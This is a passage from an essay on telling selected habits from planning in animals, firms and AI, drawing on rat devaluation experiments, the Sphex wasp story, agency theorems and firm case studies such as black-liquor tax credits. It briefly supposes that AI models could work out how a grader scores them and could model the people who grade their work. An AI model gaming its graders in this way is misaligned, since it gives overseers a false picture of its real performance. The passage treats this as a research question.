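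In the case they consider realistic, the individual knows the local facts but not the inherited ones. They prove, under some assumptions about how the two kinds of information combine, that a desire for offspring plus a built-in liking for certain acts leads to the best choices. For example, mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good, so people can choose well without knowing any immunology. The built-in liking should count for more when the inherited information is more precise relative to the individual's own.

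The remaining possibility is that an individual learns from its own offspring, as the nesting animal in the table does. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, show that it would learn badly because it has too few offspring. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual tries each once, commits to whichever produced more and picks at random if they tie. It ends up with A only two times in three, whereas an individual with an inborn preference for A always chooses it. Individuals with the inborn preference average 1.67 offspring, and those that experiment average about 1.56. Starting from equal numbers, those with the inborn preference would be twice as common after ten generations.

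An inborn preference for an option helps only if that option has been available for many generations, so an animal can't rely on one to choose between two unfamiliar valleys. But a hungry animal can try both and compare how much it eats, which gives it hundreds of meals to learn from instead of two or three births. Robson's main argument for drives is that they let an individual learn quickly in new surroundings by using what its ancestors' experience established about food. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that a simple rule of thumb, with no beliefs about probabilities, is enough for optimal adaptation if the individual's likings match the rate at which each outcome produces offspring. In an experiment Robson cites, great tits choosing between two food sources with unknown chances of success gave up some food early on to find out which was better,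 and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

### Vromen's objections

The philosopher Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, thinks Robson has explained the wrong thing, because Robson assumes that likings already exist and shows the value of memory and comparison. Robson's rule of thumb requires an animal to try the options in turn and keep a running total of the difference between them until that total is large enough to act on. An animal with the same likings but no memory might stay after a good result, switch after a bad one, and never settle on one option. Vromen adds that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors faced such problems or ever competed with automata.

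Vromen is right that likings are of little use without some memory, but a simple memory can be enough. Spurrett points to computer programs that learn by "model-free" reinforcement. Such a program keeps a ranking of actions for each situation, compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected, and uses the difference to adjust the ranking. It doesn't predict what will happen next. Some midbrain neurons behave similarly, becoming more active at unexpected signs of reward but not when an expected reward arrives. Spurrett concludes that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. He also warns that such programs often get a lot of help. A program that learns chess, for example, is usually given the position of every piece, so it doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight.

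A more serious objection is that Robson compares only two designs, the automaton and the flexible chooser. Evolutionary psychologists favor a set of specialized mechanisms, each with its own trigger, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues similarly propose "fast and frugal heuristics", shortcuts that use very little information. Reed warblers show how this could work. Cuckoos lay lookalike eggs in their nests, and Spurrett suggests that a mechanism could make a warbler readier to reject an egg if the bird has laid none that season or has recently seen a cuckoo. The warbler would respond sensibly to its circumstances without planning or comparing eggs with anything else on a common scale.

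Vromen also disputes Robson's accounting. He sees no reason why inborn behavior should work through pairs of foods, and argues that comparing likings takes effort every time, while a rule avoids that effort and the mistakes it brings. These objections weaken the calculation with 4,950 rules, but a set of specialized mechanisms would still have to grow as new kinds of problem appeared. Vromen notes that part of the disagreement is about history. Specialized mechanisms would have served our ancestors better if they mostly met the same problems repeatedly, but general deliberation might have been worth the extra effort if they met many new ones.

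### From trial and error to planning

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a ladder of four kinds of creature, distinguished by how they come to behave well. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error, repeating what brought a reward. Popperian creatures can try out an action in their heads before taking it, which lets their theories "die in our stead", as the philosopher Karl Popper put it. Gregorian creatures also use thinking tools they get from others, above all language. Dennett (2018) says the ladder describes a few major differences in "idealized, oversimplified terms".

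Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, finds that the lower part of the ladder holds up fairly well if one adds a rung. Learning that one event predicts another is extremely widespread, and even a worm with 302 neurons can do it. Researchers have found learning from the results of one's own actions in fewer groups, including bees and crabs, and apparently only in groups that can also do the simpler kind. He thinks the higher abilities branch like a tree instead of following a single order. For example, learning from others can evolve without the ability to test actions in the head.

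Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett sometimes sets the bar for Popperian creatures too low. Dennett sometimes counts any animal that uses information to filter what it tries, which would include fish. Real planning requires assessing the predicted consequences of an act before performing it. Godfrey-Smith considers this clear only in people, though possible in some other mammals and birds. An animal with a related ability could see the wind shake fruit from a branch and realize that it could shake the branch itself. In an experiment based on this idea, two-year-old children discovered the new action, while the famously clever New Caledonian crows only repeated actions that had already brought them food.

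Dennett's ladder describes how creatures choose, not what they want, but its order suggests why human planning serves proxies for fitness. Our ancestors probably had likings long before they could plan, because the brain's reward centers are, as Robson notes, much older than the enlarged frontal lobes people use for deliberate decisions. Once our ancestors could plan, they could use the likings that had rewarded past acts to judge imagined ones too. Planning would have made them better at getting what they already wanted, without requiring a new desire for descendants.

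### What favors each design

Fixed rules have the advantage over thinking when an organism meets few kinds of situation, those situations recur for many generations, and an easily detected cue tells them apart. Thinking places heavier demands on the organism; human brains, for example, use an unusual amount of energy, make childbirth dangerous and take years to mature.

Drives work better than fixed rules when conditions change faster than genes can follow, as long as the things an organism is driven to seek remain valuable. Learning by trial and error may then be enough. Planning is worth the extra effort when there are many options and a bad trial could be fatal, provided the individual can predict results well enough to avoid that trial. For example, a forager who can predict that a river will flood can avoid crossing it at a dangerous time.

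The selection criterion itself is a good goal under narrower conditions. The usual proxies have to lose their value faster than selection can adjust the drives, and the individual has to foresee how its actions will affect the criterion, or at least see the results soon enough to learn from them. Organisms have rarely met the second condition in genetic evolution, because grandchildren arrive decades after the choices that led to them. Firms can meet it more easily because they see their profits every quarter, and AI models that can work out how a grader will score them may also meet it more easily.

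## Three tests that separate selected from planned behavior

Theory can suggest which design selection would favor, but only observation can show whether a particular system plans. The useful evidence is a pattern that is more likely if the behavior was selected than if it was planned, or the reverse. Three kinds of pattern can be checked in organisms, firms and AI systems: how they respond to new opportunities, how long they take to adjust after a change, and how they behave in unfamiliar conditions.

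We have to apply each test to a specific goal. A couple on the pill ignore the chance to have more descendants, yet they may book a cheap flight within minutes of seeing it. If we asked only whether they respond to opportunities, the answer would depend on which opportunity we looked at.

### What each explanation predicts

One test is how a system responds to a new opportunity, meaning one that would clearly serve its goal and that neither the system nor anything it inherited or copied its behavior from has met before. A planner should take the opportunity soon after learning about it, before being rewarded for doing so. A system running on selected rules should ignore the opportunity unless it includes a cue the system already responds to. Some of these systems will find it by chance, and the new behavior will then spread at the speed of learning or selection.

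Lag is the persistence of a behavior after the conditions that made it successful have gone. It should be measured from when the system could know that the behavior no longer works. From then on, a planner should need only enough time to reconsider and switch, while a selected habit lasts until new experience weakens it or the systems that have it disappear. Birds on remote islands often evolve without fear of mammals. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) points out that when people bring in rats or cats, many of these species can't learn to be afraid. Conservationists then have to remove the predators or breed more fearful birds.

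The remaining test is how a system behaves off-distribution, meaning in conditions unlike those under which it was selected or trained. Planners make mistakes there too, but their mistakes should follow from false beliefs and stop when they get better information. Selected behavior follows its cues even when the result is pointless. For example, flying aquatic insects find water by the polarized light it reflects. Solar panels produce an even stronger version of this cue, and Lloyd and colleagues describe experiments in which the insects preferred the panels to water and laid their eggs on them. Adding white borders to the panels made them 10 to 26 times less attractive. A border doesn't change how suitable a panel is for eggs, so the insects were responding to the cue and not to what would happen to the eggs.

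| | Fixed rule or habit | Planning toward a proxy | Fitness-maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opportunity | Ignores it unless it carries an old cue | Takes it if it serves the proxy | Takes it if it serves the selection criterion |
| Behavior stops paying | Continues until relearning or selection removes it | Stops if the behavior no longer brings the proxy | Stops if the behavior no longer serves the criterion |
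| Off-distribution | Follows its cues, even to no purpose | Acts sensibly for the proxy, perhaps ruinously for the criterion | Acts sensibly for the criterion, given its beliefs |

A system can fail to maximize its fitness without following fixed rules. It may belong in the middle column, as most people do.

### The rat and the lever

The cleanest version of the lag test comes from animal learning. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, by making them ill after they ate it. They gave the control group the same kind of aversion to the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but doing so no longer produced anything.

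Rats that had gone off the lever food pressed less than the control rats, whether the two foods had come on separate days or alternated within a session. The control rats had been ill too, so illness in general can't explain the difference, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food came out during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to food they disliked. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad.

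The result often changes with more training, and an overtrained rat keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* cites replications in animals and humans of what it calls the classic effect, in which subjects respond to the loss of value after moderate training but not after extensive training.

The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that two systems in the brain compete for control. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes them as a "tree" and a "cache". The tree is a model of the task that can be searched for the best sequence of steps. The cache learns in the model-free way that Spurrett described, storing only how much reward each action has brought in each situation. In the simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*,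 the food is worth 1 during training and −1 after it has been paired with poison. A rat using the tree can work out that pressing leads to food now worth −1, so it has no reason to press. A rat using the cache still has a value near 1 stored for pressing. If each unrewarded press lowered that value by a tenth, an invented rate, the value would fall below half its starting level after seven presses. The stored value would fall just as slowly in a control rat, so a difference in pressing between the two groups is evidence for the tree.

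Daw and colleagues suggested that whichever system is less uncertain controls behavior. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that tree search introduces calculation errors, while cached values are learned slowly but become more reliable with experience. Tree search should therefore have the advantage early in training, and cached values should have it later.

Later experiments fit this sequence less well. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol still responded to its loss of value after at least 100 training sessions, although individuals differed. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats lost this sensitivity within a few sessions when the appearance of the lever signaled the start of each trial. *Identification of an unconventional process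 of instrumental learning* found no sensitivity after two or eight sessions, but clear sensitivity after sixteen. So we can't infer that a behavior has become a habit from its long history, and we have even less reason to infer that a recent behavior is planned. To find out, we have to change the value of the outcome and see whether the behavior changes.

A rat that passes is planning to get food, but this says nothing about whether it has any interest in descendants.

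### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known example of senseless behavior off-distribution is a story about a digger wasp, *Sphex*. The wasp paralyzes a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

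Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre did report the forty repetitions, but a few lines later he described another colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. He believed God had created each species with its instincts, and he treated the quicker wasps as exceptions. Around 1900, the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on a related species. Their wasp skipped the inspection after four rounds on one day, four on the next and seven on the last. The engineer Dean Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result when he retold the story in 1963, although the book from which the modern version probably comes gave it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

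Jane Brockmann's results from 1985 are the most systematic that Keijzer reports. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve inspected the burrow again all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. This is fairly good evidence of a strong routine, since a person would hardly inspect the same burrow fifteen times in a row. But the results don't support the claim that the wasps can't do anything else.

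The visit may also be more useful than the story suggests. Some wasps use it to turn around inside the burrow so that they can grip the prey properly, and Brockmann thought that prey pulled in backwards could easily get stuck. An observer who doesn't know what a behavior is for can mistake a useful precaution for a pointless one. For the same reason, Lloyd and colleagues require anyone who claims a mismatch to identify the trait, the environment it evolved in and the new environment, and to show how the trait fares in both.

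### Acting differently if the world were different

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state in general terms what the rat experiment tests. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training an AI system as an agent, but generally not the trained system if it can no longer change its responses.

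Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that knows about the change and is after the cheese will now go left.

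The same method can separate what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. Similarly, if access to officials no longer affected profits, a firm that sought access for the sake of profit would stop seeking it, but a firm with a drive for political standing would continue.

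Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose their best response and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to change how each part of the environment works, in a way the agents can notice and respond to. The definition also allows an agent to learn about a change through repeated trials, so the mouse could pass by trial and error. A test for planning therefore has to require the right response before any trials, as the rat experiment did.

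Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly the best decision after each of a large set of changes. A causal model describes what affects what and how strongly. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that different environments call for different decisions, and that the decision doesn't itself alter the environment, a condition that diagnosis fits better than business strategy does. The changes must also cover every relevant variable, and the result holds for almost all environments.

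In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues vary the goals instead of the environment. They assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, whose rules stay the same and in which it can get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action really leads to a certain result with probability *P*, then the agent's choices reveal an estimate of *P* that is off by at most

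√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's grip sometimes fails, and the robot must bet in advance on either at most *k* successful grips in 100 tries or more than *k*. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. If it switches bets at around *k* = 70, we can infer from its choices that the grip works about 70% of the time, whether or not anyone can find this number inside the robot.

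Richens and colleagues also prove, however, that even a perfect agent need not contain any model for goals that a single action can achieve. Success at such goals is therefore poor evidence of planning. They also point out that their main theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan. Strictly, an enormous table of correct responses would contain a model in this sense too. But selection acts only on situations that have occurred, so it is hard to see how it could have produced such a table for thousands of goals that nobody had ever set.

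Later work has weakened the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything, and requires success on fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that an agent need only perform well on average, not on every goal. Nayebi also stresses that competence is evidence only of the distinctions that the tasks test. An AI system that handles a thousand programming problems must know a lot about programs, but its success may not tell us whether it models the people who grade its work.

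### What can spoil a test

A planner can fail the lag test because it has stopped planning. A manager may have worked out a pricing policy ten years ago and repeated it ever since. This is a cached plan, a routine that came from planning but now runs without it. The overtrained rat may have something similar. Caching is often reasonable. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes models in which planning takes over only when its greater accuracy is worth the time and effort. A better test therefore checks whether the behavior changes when more is at stake. If the manager reconsiders the policy when it threatens the whole firm, she was able to plan all along. The tests measure what controls a behavior now, and can't by themselves show how it began.

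Switching can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose a new method would earn a firm *b* a year instead of *a*, the firm expects to use it for *T* years, and switching costs *S*. The firm should stay with the old method if

(*b* − *a*) × *T* < *S*.

If switching to a new method costs $12 million for a gain of $2 million a year over five years, a firm that planned perfectly would keep the old method and look as if it were acting out of habit. New firms have nothing to switch from, so if they also choose the old method, switching costs can't be the explanation.

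Imitation lets a system that doesn't plan respond quickly to something new. Alchian's businessmen who copied successful rivals could have adopted a new practice within a year without understanding why it worked. But imitators tend to reproduce irrelevant details along with useful ones, and they tend to move after someone else, so the first firm to take an opportunity is the most informative case.

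Sometimes a planner doesn't know about the opportunity, or doesn't know that its old behavior has lost its value. Rats trained to work for a sweet drink while very thirsty didn't slow down when they were less thirsty, unless they had already tried the drink in that state and learned that it was worth less to them. Before concluding that a system ignores consequences, we should make sure that it knows them. This is harder with wasps than with people and language models, because we can't tell wasps what the consequences are.

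Finally, a situation may be new to the experimenter but not to the system. Some digger wasps nest on sandy slopes, where prey often slides away from the entrance on its own. Keijzer describes one wasp that lost her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. She may have invented this solution, but wasps on slopes have faced the same problem for many generations, so selection could also have produced it. The difficulty is greater with a language model trained on much of the internet, because almost any test may resemble something in its training text.

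Fast adjustment can also be a product of selection. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, describe how organisms track change on several timescales, from quick physiological adjustments through development to genetic evolution. A lowlander who moves to the mountains begins to acclimatize without planning to. A short lag is therefore good evidence of planning only if selection had no chance to prepare the system for that kind of change.

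### How much one test is worth

A small calculation shows how far these problems should limit our confidence. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose we think it equally likely that a firm plans its dealings with regulators and that it only follows habits, and we then see it take a new opportunity. By Bayes' rule, we should multiply our odds by

*P*(takes it | plans) / *P*(takes it | doesn't plan).

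Say that a firm that plans takes the opportunity 80% of the time, and otherwise hasn't heard of it or finds switching too expensive. Among firms that don't plan, one in five copies a rival that does, and so also takes it 80% of the time. The rest stumble on it 10% of the time. A firm that doesn't plan therefore takes it with probability

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

The ratio is 0.8/0.24, or about 3.3, which raises the probability that the firm plans from 50% to 77%. If the firm had ignored the opportunity, the probability would have dropped to 21%.

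Now suppose the firm also drops an old practice promptly and behaves sensibly in an unfamiliar market, and that each of these tests has the same pass rates. If the three results were independent, we could multiply by 3.3 three times, for odds of about 37 to 1, or 97%. But a firm that copies a good planner is likely to pass all three tests for the same reason. The chance of three passes is 0.8³ = 0.512 for a firm that plans and

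0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.103

for one that doesn't. The odds are then only about 5 to 1, or 83%. More tests of this kind would hardly help, because a fifth of the firms that don't plan would do as well on them as the planners.

A test that firms can't pass by copying would be much more useful. Suppose after the first result we find an opportunity that no rival has yet taken, so imitators do no better on it than other firms that don't plan. Passing this second test would raise the odds to about 27 to 1, or 96%, after two tests instead of three.

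## How quickly firms exploit new loopholes and learn new markets

A change in tax law is a convenient test of whether firms plan, because it creates an opportunity on a known date and the payments show which firms took it. One such change led American paper mills to add diesel to a fuel that burns well without it.

### Black liquor

Pulp mills cook wood chips in chemicals and take out the fibers, which leaves a fluid called black liquor. Reason's *Black Liquor Binge* (2009) reports that mills had burned it since the 1930s to recover the chemicals and power their machinery. In 2009 it also became a source of cash, through a tax credit for fuel mixtures. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit*, a draft proposal to end the payments, a mixture of alternative and ordinary fuel earned 50 cents for each gallon of alternative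 fuel if at least 0.1% of the mixture was ordinary fuel such as diesel. Firms that owed too little fuel tax to use the whole credit received the rest as a payment, with no upper limit. A mill that mixed one gallon of diesel into 999 gallons of black liquor therefore earned $499.50.

The timeline below also draws on a spring 2009 Associated Press story and Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013).

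| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Congress creates the credit, with vehicles in mind | Reason |
| 2007 | Congress widens it, at a forecast cost of $61 million a year | Associated Press |
| Late 2008 | Verso Paper and International Paper apply to the tax authority | Reason |
| February 2009 | Verso receives $29.7 million for the last quarter of 2008 | Reason |
| March 2009 | Verso discloses the payment, and two weeks later a JPMorgan analyst explains how other companies could benefit | Reason |
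| April 2009 | A preliminary estimate in Congress puts the cost at $3.3 billion | Associated Press |
| End of 2009 | The credit expires after paying out about $9 billion for the year, including an estimate for private firms | Natural Resources Canada |

Discovery was slow, considering the money involved. About three dozen companies eventually collected the credit, but none is known to have applied until a year or more after Congress widened it. If each company had the same small, independent chance of noticing the opportunity each month, and the first discovery took a year, a company on its own would have needed 36 years on average. This figure is very rough because it rests on one episode. The first two applicants also applied at about the same time, so one may have learned from the other, or both from someone else. Still, the figure suggests that hardly anyone was looking for such opportunities.

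Copying was much faster. In April 2009, a week after filing for bankruptcy protection, AbitibiBowater was already preparing claims for mills in three states. Even so, producers began mixing on "widely varying dates" during 2009, according to *Cellulosic Biofuel Claims* (Wilson 2010), a memo by a lawyer at the tax authority. A company that could have collected $300 million over the full year lost $25 million for every month it waited.

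Verso and International Paper clearly pass the test for planning. They registered and added diesel before the tax authority had paid anyone to do so, and no old routine would have led them to put diesel into black liquor. It is harder to tell whether the companies that followed were planning, because an analyst had already explained the scheme. They may have understood it or simply copied their rivals.

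What the companies did next helps to settle this. In July 2010 the tax authority's lawyers concluded that black liquor also qualified for another credit, worth $1.01 a gallon. Companies could use this credit only to reduce their income tax, and to get it they had to repay the 50 cents with interest. The value of the swap depended on a company's own future profits, so copying a rival could have been a mistake. According to Natural Resources Canada, 12 of the 19 listed recipients that were still independent had reported using the new credit by the end of 2012, for about $800 million more. It expected the others to hold back if they had large past losses, because they would then have little tax to reduce. Wilson describes producers that wanted to swap only part of their credits, in whatever proportion would benefit them most, which an imitator would have been unlikely to ask for.

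### Waste gas worth more than the product

Some chemical plants responded even faster when they could earn money from waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, plants could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a gas produced in making a common refrigerant, and sell them. The rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 10 euros a credit, roughly the market price in mid-2011, destroying one tonne of the gas brought in about 117,000 euros, far more than it cost. The accounting rules therefore included safeguards to discourage plants from making extra gas just to destroy it.

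In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) describe two Russian sites that made both the refrigerant and sulfur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. In June 2011 two projects at these sites changed their method of calculation and dropped the safeguards. Waste gas rose abruptly that quarter to levels never seen there before, and stayed high. The plants were mostly producing more waste per tonne of product, so greater demand for the product can't explain the rise. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66–79% of the credits issued for periods without safeguards.

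This is good evidence of planning because it reversed what plants normally do. Less HFC-23 means more refrigerant from the same materials, so a habit developed under ordinary competition would have kept the waste down. Kollmuss herself told reporters that the data could not prove fraud, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, which also quotes a Russian expert who disputed the finding. But Schneider's earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found a similar pattern in developing countries, where plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports a more favorable analysis, which found that excess credits for some plants may have been offset by missing credits for others. That matters for the climate, but the same analysis found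 that some plants had raised production during the years used to set their baselines.

### Refunds that companies leave unclaimed

Most firms are much less alert than this. *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) examined 1.2 million cases from 1998 to 2011 in which a US company had made a loss and was entitled to a tax refund of at least $1,000. The company could deduct the loss from earlier profits and recover the tax paid on them, or carry the loss forward and deduct it from future profits. Companies claimed the refund in only 37% of cases. They were eligible for $357 billion in refunds and collected $187 billion.

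A company might have good reasons not to claim, so Zwick compares the value of the two options. With a tax rate of 35%, a loss of $100 brings an immediate refund of $35. If the company instead deducts the loss two years later, and values money a year from now at 7% less than money today, the deduction is worth

$35 / 1.07² = $30.60.

Waiting could still be better if the company expected to pay a higher tax rate later. Zwick tested this on losses made between 1998 and 2002, using each company's actual profits over the next ten years to work out what waiting would have saved. The refund was worth more than waiting in 79% of cases. Companies that didn't claim had used only about half of the loss after two years, and they never used about a quarter of it, often because they failed or did not return to profit.

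Filing costs don't explain the result either. Zwick estimates that the extra work costs most firms between $40 and $3,000, while the median refund was about $5,700. If cost were the obstacle, companies would at least claim the large refunds, but small and mid-sized companies left about half of refunds above $10,000 unclaimed, and larger ones left about a quarter of those above $100,000.

The tax return also had a box for companies wanting to give up the refund. Only 30% of those that didn't claim had ticked it. The following year, 38% had not even added the loss to the running total needed to deduct it later. Many companies seem never to have considered the choice.

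Whether a company claimed a refund depended partly on who prepared its tax return. Companies that switched from an unlicensed preparer to a certified accountant became 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim. A new manager might have both hired a better accountant and paid more attention to refunds, so Zwick looked separately at 4,912 companies whose previous preparer had died or moved at least 75 miles away. Among these companies, the difference was 8.6 points. A preparer's death or move doesn't improve the client's own planning, so the change must have come largely from the new preparer.

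Advisers can therefore bring planning to a firm that does little of its own, but they can also bring their habits. Among preparers who handled at least three eligible returns, 26% never claimed a refund for any client. A preparer who always claims out of habit would raise a client's chances of claiming as much as one who does the calculation every time. Preparers also gain little from getting the decision right, because the law forbids them to charge a share of the refund.

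The choice of tax preparer made no detectable difference for the largest companies. They were also less likely to claim worthwhile refunds than somewhat smaller companies. Zwick suggests that a claim could interfere with their other tax arrangements or complicate an audit, so some may have deliberately decided not to claim. The case that firms failed to plan is therefore stronger for small companies.

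### Learning to bid

To claim a refund, a company only has to notice it and file a form. In a new market it also has to learn how its rivals behave. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied a Texas electricity market from its opening in September 2001 to January 2003. Power companies there submitted hourly bids to raise or lower their output, so that supply would match demand at the last minute. Hortaçsu and Puller knew the companies' production costs and could work out what each should have bid. They scored performance as

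(actual profit − profit from staying out) / (best possible profit − profit from staying out).

Reliant, one of the two largest companies, scored 79%. TXU, the other, scored 39%, and about half of the 35 companies scored 15% or less. Two did worse than if they had stayed out. The usual mistake was to demand too good a price. For example, Guadalupe Power Partners had a plant that could adjust its output at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour. In one auction it offered no extra power until the price reached $33, and it would not cut production until the price fell to $11, although buying power would have been cheaper than making it at any price below $28.

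Every company would have done better by following a simple rule that Hortaçsu and Puller tested. The rule was to assume that rivals would bid as they had three days earlier and to choose the best response. It would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for bidding with perfect hindsight.

Companies with more at stake did better. Among those that ran their own bidding, a company that should have sold 100 megawatts more scored about 9 points higher. Hortaçsu and Puller think this is because of the cost of a trading desk, which one market participant put at about $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. Staying out made sense for the city of Denton's utility, which could have earned at most $31 in the hour they studied. Guadalupe had less reason to stay out. It earned $140 out of a possible $2,380, and earning the difference in about 450 hours a year would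 have covered a desk's running costs. We don't know how many such hours there were, because the study covers only one early-evening hour each weekday. Size also doesn't fully explain the scores. The small city of Bryan's utility scored 45%, while Central Power and Light, with as much at stake as Guadalupe, scored 8%.

Performance improved by about 3 percentage points every 100 days. At that rate, a company that started at 15% would need about six years to reach Reliant's level. Several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to analyze how well their past bids had done, which makes it hard to learn even by trial and error.

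Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018), in *Just Starting Out*, studied a British market that was new to every company in it. Electricity grids need some power stations to stand ready to adjust their output at short notice. British stations provided this service at a fixed price until November 2005, then set their own prices every month. The average price rose from £3.10 to £7.20 per megawatt-hour by February 2007, fell to £4.80 by May 2009 and then stayed between £4.30 and £5.10. Demand and costs had hardly changed for most of this time, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the swings mainly to learning. After three and a half to four years, prices were consistent with each company choosing its best bid given the others' bids.

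In the first months some companies experimented, some followed the leader and others didn't change their bids. Ian Foy, a manager at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Drax hired a trader for this market in 2006, and within a year its revenue from the market had more than tripled. Rising prices and Drax's relatively new plant, which suited the grid operator, also contributed. Drax later ran what looks like a planned experiment. It raised its price for exactly two months, long enough for rivals to see the increase and follow, and lowered it again when none did.

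Slow learning is not by itself evidence against planning, since no company in 2005 could have known how the others would bid. While prices were falling, the bids fitted a model in which companies predicted their rivals' behavior from recent bids and chose whatever then looked most profitable. That model fitted better than one in which they already knew the right answer. But Doraszelski and colleagues note that researchers have found it hard in laboratory experiments to distinguish this kind of prediction from simply repeating whatever has paid. Some of the companies may have been closer to Dennett's Skinnerian creatures than to his Popperian ones.

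### Who lobbied when the visas ran out

In 2004 the annual limit on H-1B visas, which allow American companies to hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 back to 65,000 when a temporary increase passed by Congress expired. This gave many companies a new reason to lobby. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, used the drop to see which companies would react.

Kerr and colleagues followed 171 large companies with many patents. They estimated how much each company depended on skilled-worker visas from the number of applications it filed and the share of its patents that went to inventors with Chinese or Indian names. Between 2003 and 2004, the proportion of companies lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6% to 12%. Companies that depended more on the visas reacted more strongly, and this was not part of a general increase in their lobbying. The issues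 these companies lobbied on closely matched their interests, as we would expect if they were planning.

Companies that had not recently lobbied rarely started over the visas. Every company that lobbied on the visas in 2004 had lobbied on something in 2003. In a wider sample of 3,260 listed companies, only Nike lobbied on the visas between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years. Other companies needed the visas badly but did not lobby on the issue.

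Kerr and colleagues explain this by the cost of starting to lobby. A company has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business and build relationships with politicians. After that, it makes sense to continue, which would explain why 92% of the companies that lobby in one year also lobby in the next. If they are right, a planner would have behaved exactly as these companies did. But it's also possible that companies without lobbyists had nobody whose job was to ask whether Washington could help. These were very large companies, and an outside lobbyist's fee would probably have been small compared with the cost of losing engineers. Some may have relied on industry associations instead, although Kerr and colleagues think direct lobbying mattered more in this case.

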